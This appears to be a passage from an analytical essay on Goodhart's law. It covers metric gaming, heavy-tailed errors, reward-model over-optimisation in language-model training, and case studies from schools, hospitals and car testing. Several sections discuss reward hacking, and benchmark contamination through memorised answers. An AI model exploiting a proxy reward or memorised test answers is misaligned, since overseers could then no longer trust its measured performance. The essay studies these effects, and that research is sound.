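An audit lowers x. Suppose a unit of gaming adds 3 points, but auditors find and cancel two-thirds of the false points. The worker can then expect only 1 point per unit, so x falls from 3 to 1. The score now rises by 2b instead of 10b, but the goal gains 0.5b instead of losing 0.5b. A manager who watched only the score might conclude that the audit had made the scheme worse.

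Outside examiners in Andhra Pradesh probably kept x low in this way. In Kenya, getting one more pupil to sit a paper added far more to a school's total than teaching a pupil a little more. Manheim also recommends keeping some criteria secret, choosing them at random or deciding on them afterwards, all of which make it harder to aim at the metric alone. But people may find it unfair to be judged by rules they could not see. In an earlier draft, Manheim advises designers to imagine how people would game a metric before introducing it.

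#### Unequal opportunities to game

For a ranking, differences in x matter more than its average. Suppose two equally able workers have x = 0.4 and x = 3. The second, who finds gaming easier, gains 10b points and harms the goal, while the first gains 1.16b points and helps it, so they are ranked in the wrong order. If both had x = 3, their scores would be equally inflated and neither would get an unfair lead. This fits the language model benchmarks, where contamination threatened the ranking mainly when some models had far more of it than others.

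#### Effort taken from other work

In the example, gaming does not make real work any harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume instead that cost depends on total effort, because all tasks draw on the same attention. If the cost is (w + g)²/2, the worker puts all their effort into whichever activity earns more, so a small change in x around 1 can turn a good metric into a harmful one. When x = 0.4, nobody games and the goal rises by b, but when x = 3, nobody does any extra real work and the goal falls by 1.5b.

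Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this assumption to teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be best when an employer cannot measure important work that competes for a teacher's time. They also found that it helps to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first job do not draw effort away from the second.

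The Indian trial did not show the loss in science and social studies that this model would predict. The model assumes that subjects compete for attention, but teachers may have found extra time outside school hours, and better reading can help pupils in science. The trial did not test curiosity or spoken communication, however, so it does not settle the critics' more specific worry.

### When one large error decides the winner

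Selection can fail even if nobody games the metric. If errors are normally distributed, a wider search still finds better candidates, although their scores exaggerate how good they are. But if a few errors are enormous, a wider search may not find better candidates.

Suppose candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals true value, except that 1 candidate in 1,000 has a fault that adds at least 100 points. The faults are unrelated to true value, and their sizes follow a power law, so larger faults become rare only slowly.

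| Candidates | Chance that at least one has a fault | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | About 0 |

Searching through 100 candidates usually finds a good one, but searching through 10,000 almost always finds the one with the largest fault, and that candidate is no better on average than a random pick. The faulty method in *The Little Scientist* had a similar effect because larger samples were more likely to include it.

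The general condition concerns the tail of the error distribution. An error X has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0,

e^(ts) · P(X > s) → ∞ as s → ∞.

In words, the chance of an error larger than s shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of the true value V, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, then

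E[V | V + X ≥ s] → E[V] as s → ∞.

When a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from a high true value, so choosing only candidates with such scores is no better than choosing at random. A very high score usually requires a high true value as well as a lucky error if the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true values have no upper limit, stricter selection can raise the expected true value without limit.

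#### Comparing the two tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the correlation between score and goal changes among the top scorers. When the goal has an upper limit and the score's errors follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the selected group's average on the goal, then lowers it until it returns to the average of an unselected group. During the decline, score and goal are negatively correlated within the selected group, so higher scorers tend to do worse on the goal.

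They estimate roughly from this that if score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49 per cent may already do harm. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Few practical metrics could meet that standard, but these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In another of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the correlation became clearly negative only when about one in four million were selected.

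The result reverses when exceptional true values are more common than exceptional errors. If both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. The metric becomes a better guide near the top because an extremely high score most likely belongs to a candidate who really is extremely good. The important question is therefore whether the errors have a heavier tail than the true values.

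El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a score that underestimated how much past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score reached 986 on the goal, while the best version reached 56,539. They present this as an illustration, since they chose the user's behaviour themselves.

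#### Errors that depend on merit

Light tails offer little protection if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else has an exact score. A score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. However strict the selection, the expected true value never rises above 1, although the errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the mediocre candidates those closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score.)

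In most of the cases, nobody has measured how often very large errors occur. Kaggle's comparisons of public and private scores come closest, because they cover thousands of submissions. They showed that very large errors were uncommon when both sets of data came from the same source. A test scored from 0 to 100 per cent also limits the size of the error, but the error can still be large enough to do damage, since a model that has memorised the answers can score 100 per cent without much ability.

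### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, software that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model's score is the metric, and the goal is answers that people actually like. Researchers can increase the optimisation pressure in small steps and see how well the answers meet the goal, which nobody could do with hospitals or schools.

The best-known early experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were expensive, so they used one large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They then:

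1. Had the gold model choose between pairs of answers.
2. Trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices.
3. Optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score.
4. Checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed

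gold score = d(a − cd).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and c depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting value at d = a/c.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000. Because d grows slowly with the number of answers, this increase raised it only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

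Regressional error cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues point out that with independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score, just more slowly. Heavy tails could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two publicly available reward models. The scores were close to a normal distribution on answers written by a language model, although a test on random text was less clear. Kwa and colleagues could not search every possible answer, and the models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality, so an answer that exploits a proxy's mistakes may be bad for the same reason that it scores well.

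Newer systems still have this problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as in the earlier experiment, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation in several newer training methods as well as in selection among finished answers. However, both this experiment and the earlier one used a model in place of people, so neither shows exactly when human users would notice a decline.

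A metric can also correlate reasonably well with reference scores overall but be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement a perfect judge would have made over picking at random.

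Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Agreement there does not help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, it achieved 61 per cent of the possible improvement, up from 21 per cent with separate scores on the same pairs. That test included some deliberately bad answers, which made the choice easier. Nobody had optimised answers for these scores over repeated rounds, so the scores were already poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt before any over-optimisation.

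### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on the features discussed so far. "Recognisable" means that people could tell, or the product itself could detect, what the test would cover and treat that differently from everything else. Each entry is a judgement that simplifies a mixed result.

| Case | Causal position | Ease of gaming | Recognisable test | Feedback | Renewal | What stayed informative |
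|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Symptom | Hard with general methods | Yes, public pictures | Usually one score | None | Order and most of change, not level |
| Kaggle public leaderboards | Symptom | Hard with ordinary entries | Partly, items mixed with private ones | One precise score per entry | Sealed items at the end | Usually level and change, and broad order |
| GPU kernels | Symptom | Easy, with special code | Yes | Results for every measured configuration | None | Change, in 37 of 53 faster programs |
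| Language model benchmarks | Symptom | Varies with training data | Often, public questions | Often all questions and answers | Occasional replacement | Broad order, not small gaps at the top |
| IIHS crash ratings | Cause | Expensive on the tested side | Yes, but the structure is fixed | Detailed measurements | Harder tests as scores saturated | Order, at least between good and poor |
| Car emissions tests | Symptom | Easy, with engine settings | Yes, even during the test | Exact readings | New procedure in 2017 | Little of level or recent change, order mostly unchecked |
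| English waiting lists | Part of the goal | Moderate | Yes, known limits | Each patient's wait | Limits tightened in steps | Change relative to Scotland, not level |
| Emergency department targets | Cause and part of the goal | Easy near the limit | Yes, known limit | Each patient's time | Rare | Early change, not times near the limit |
| Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh | Symptom | Hard, with outside examiners | Partly, mostly new questions | Test results | Mostly new questions | Change |
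| Prizes in Kenya | Symptom | Easy, by entering more pupils | Partly, familiar format | Exam results | Yearly | Little clear evidence of change |

Ease of gaming matches the results best, since metrics that were hard to game kept much of their information and lost less than the easily gamed ones. But this is partly circular, because a metric looks easy to game once people have gamed it. Before the Kenyan trial, its designers thought they had discouraged schools from leaving pupils out, and they may not have expected participation to account for most of the gain.

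Replacing old tests with new ones is a much weaker explanation for why some metrics held. The ImageNet test pictures stayed the same for years and still ranked models well. European regulators replaced their emissions test, and the gap between official and real emissions soon began to grow again. OpenAI recommended a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and withdrew the recommendation within months. A new test can undo saturation, as with crash ratings, but it will fail too if people can game it as easily as the old one.

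### What the closest comparisons show

The best evidence about a feature comes from comparisons in which little else changes. When IIHS crashed the Toyota RAV4 on each side, the manufacturer, car and laboratory were the same, and the main difference was that only the driver's side had counted towards the rating. The driver's side was stronger, which is good evidence that manufacturers improved what IIHS measured and could do so without improving the rest.

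Emissions tests are harder to compare with crash ratings. Emissions results were much further from performance on the road, probably because cars could switch settings for the test. But emissions limits were also a legal requirement, whereas a good crash rating mainly helped sales. Researchers also checked the two differently, comparing crash ratings with the ranking of death rates and emissions results with the actual amounts emitted.

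Allouah and Duchi's router experiment is more convincing evidence about the effect of feedback than any comparison between cases in the table, because only the leaderboard's rules changed. Gallego partly isolated the effect of recognition by rerunning three tasks without the leaked configuration. Both findings concern software that could treat individual test cases differently. The same extra detail might be much less useful to a school or hospital trying to game a metric.

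The four New Zealand hospitals show that a metric can become easier to game over time. Their official times stopped tracking total stays after 2010, once the hospitals had made many of the easier improvements. In the effort model, x depends on how much effort further real improvements take, so a metric can hold while easy improvements remain and fail once they run out.

#### Features that go together

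India and Kenya differed in too many ways to identify one cause. The Kenyan exam records are direct evidence that the rule for missing pupils mattered, but they do not show how much the exam format or the shared prizes contributed.

How easy a test is to game is also hard to separate from whether people can recognise it, because recognisable tests are usually easier to game. The crash tests are the main exception, since manufacturers knew exactly what IIHS would do and still had to build a stronger car. This suggests that recognition does the most harm when it lets someone change their behaviour only for the test, although one exception is weak evidence for a general rule.

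The independent checks also differed in how closely they resembled the original metric. The main ImageNet and Kaggle checks used data much like the original, and progress on ImageNet looked much less impressive on practical datasets. The crash studies used actual deaths, a much more demanding check. A metric that passed a close check might have failed a more distant one, so the entries in the "what stayed informative" column are not directly comparable.

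### Explaining results that are already known

With only ten cases, there is a serious risk that an explanation chosen after the results are known fits them by chance. Suppose five metrics held and five failed, and an irrelevant feature is present or absent in each case as if by a coin toss. The feature, or its absence, would match the results with no more than one exception about 2 per cent of the time. Someone who considered 20 such features would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one that matched this well. The real cases are less clear-cut, since most metrics kept some information and lost some.

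Some of the explanation predates the results: Holmstrom and Milgrom published their model in 1991, before the Kenyan and Indian trials, and used teacher bonuses as an example. But older ideas also led to wrong expectations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that tasks compete for attention would have suggested a loss in the school subjects that the Indian trial didn't reward. Blum and Hardt's worst-case calculations allowed for much larger errors on Kaggle than Roelofs and colleagues found. Tenbensel and colleagues expected the worst-performing hospitals to game the most, but found more gaming as hospitals approached the target.

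This objection applies much less to the experiments, because the researchers changed the feature themselves. Allouah and Duchi chose how much feedback to release, and Bertran and colleagues chose whether agents could see the validation data. Their results support limiting detailed feedback and access to test answers. For public services and cars, the claim about ease of gaming is still mostly an explanation after the fact. A stronger test would have people rate new metrics for ease of gaming in advance and compare the ratings with an independent check several years later.

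### Whether the successful metrics faced enough pressure

The successful metrics may also have held because the rewards attached to them were too small to make them fail. In the basic effort model, a larger reward increases the benefit from a good metric and the harm from a bad one, but it never turns one into the other. A larger reward can turn a good metric into a bad one if there is an initial hurdle to gaming it, such as the time needed to find a trick or the risk of losing a job.

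Gaming earns the worker b²x²/2 after the cost of the effort, so it is worth starting only if that exceeds this starting cost, F. With x = 3 and F = 2, gaming would earn 1.125 at b = 0.5. This is less than F, so the worker does only real work, and the score and the goal both rise by 0.5. At b = 1, gaming would earn 4.5, so the worker starts gaming, and the score rises by 10 while the goal falls by 0.5. Testing the metric only with the smaller reward would not reveal this problem.

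Weak pressure limits what the Indian result can show, because the average bonus was only about 3 per cent of pay. The same limit applies to Kaggle, where competitors had less reason to overfit the public leaderboard because doing so risked losing on the private one. But weak pressure cannot explain the whole pattern. The Kenyan prizes were worth about as much as the Indian bonuses, yet they raised participation more clearly than learning. For decades, car manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to earn good crash ratings, and the ratings still separated safer cars from more dangerous ones. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times, and waits still fell on every set of figures that Propper and colleagues examined.

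The English hospitals also give some evidence of what happens as pressure increases. As more patients neared the limit, suspensions and removals from the waiting list grew proportionally faster than admissions. Some suspensions and removals were legitimate, so they do not measure gaming exactly. Still, the same pressure produced more real work and probably more gaming, and a much stronger target could have changed the balance between them.
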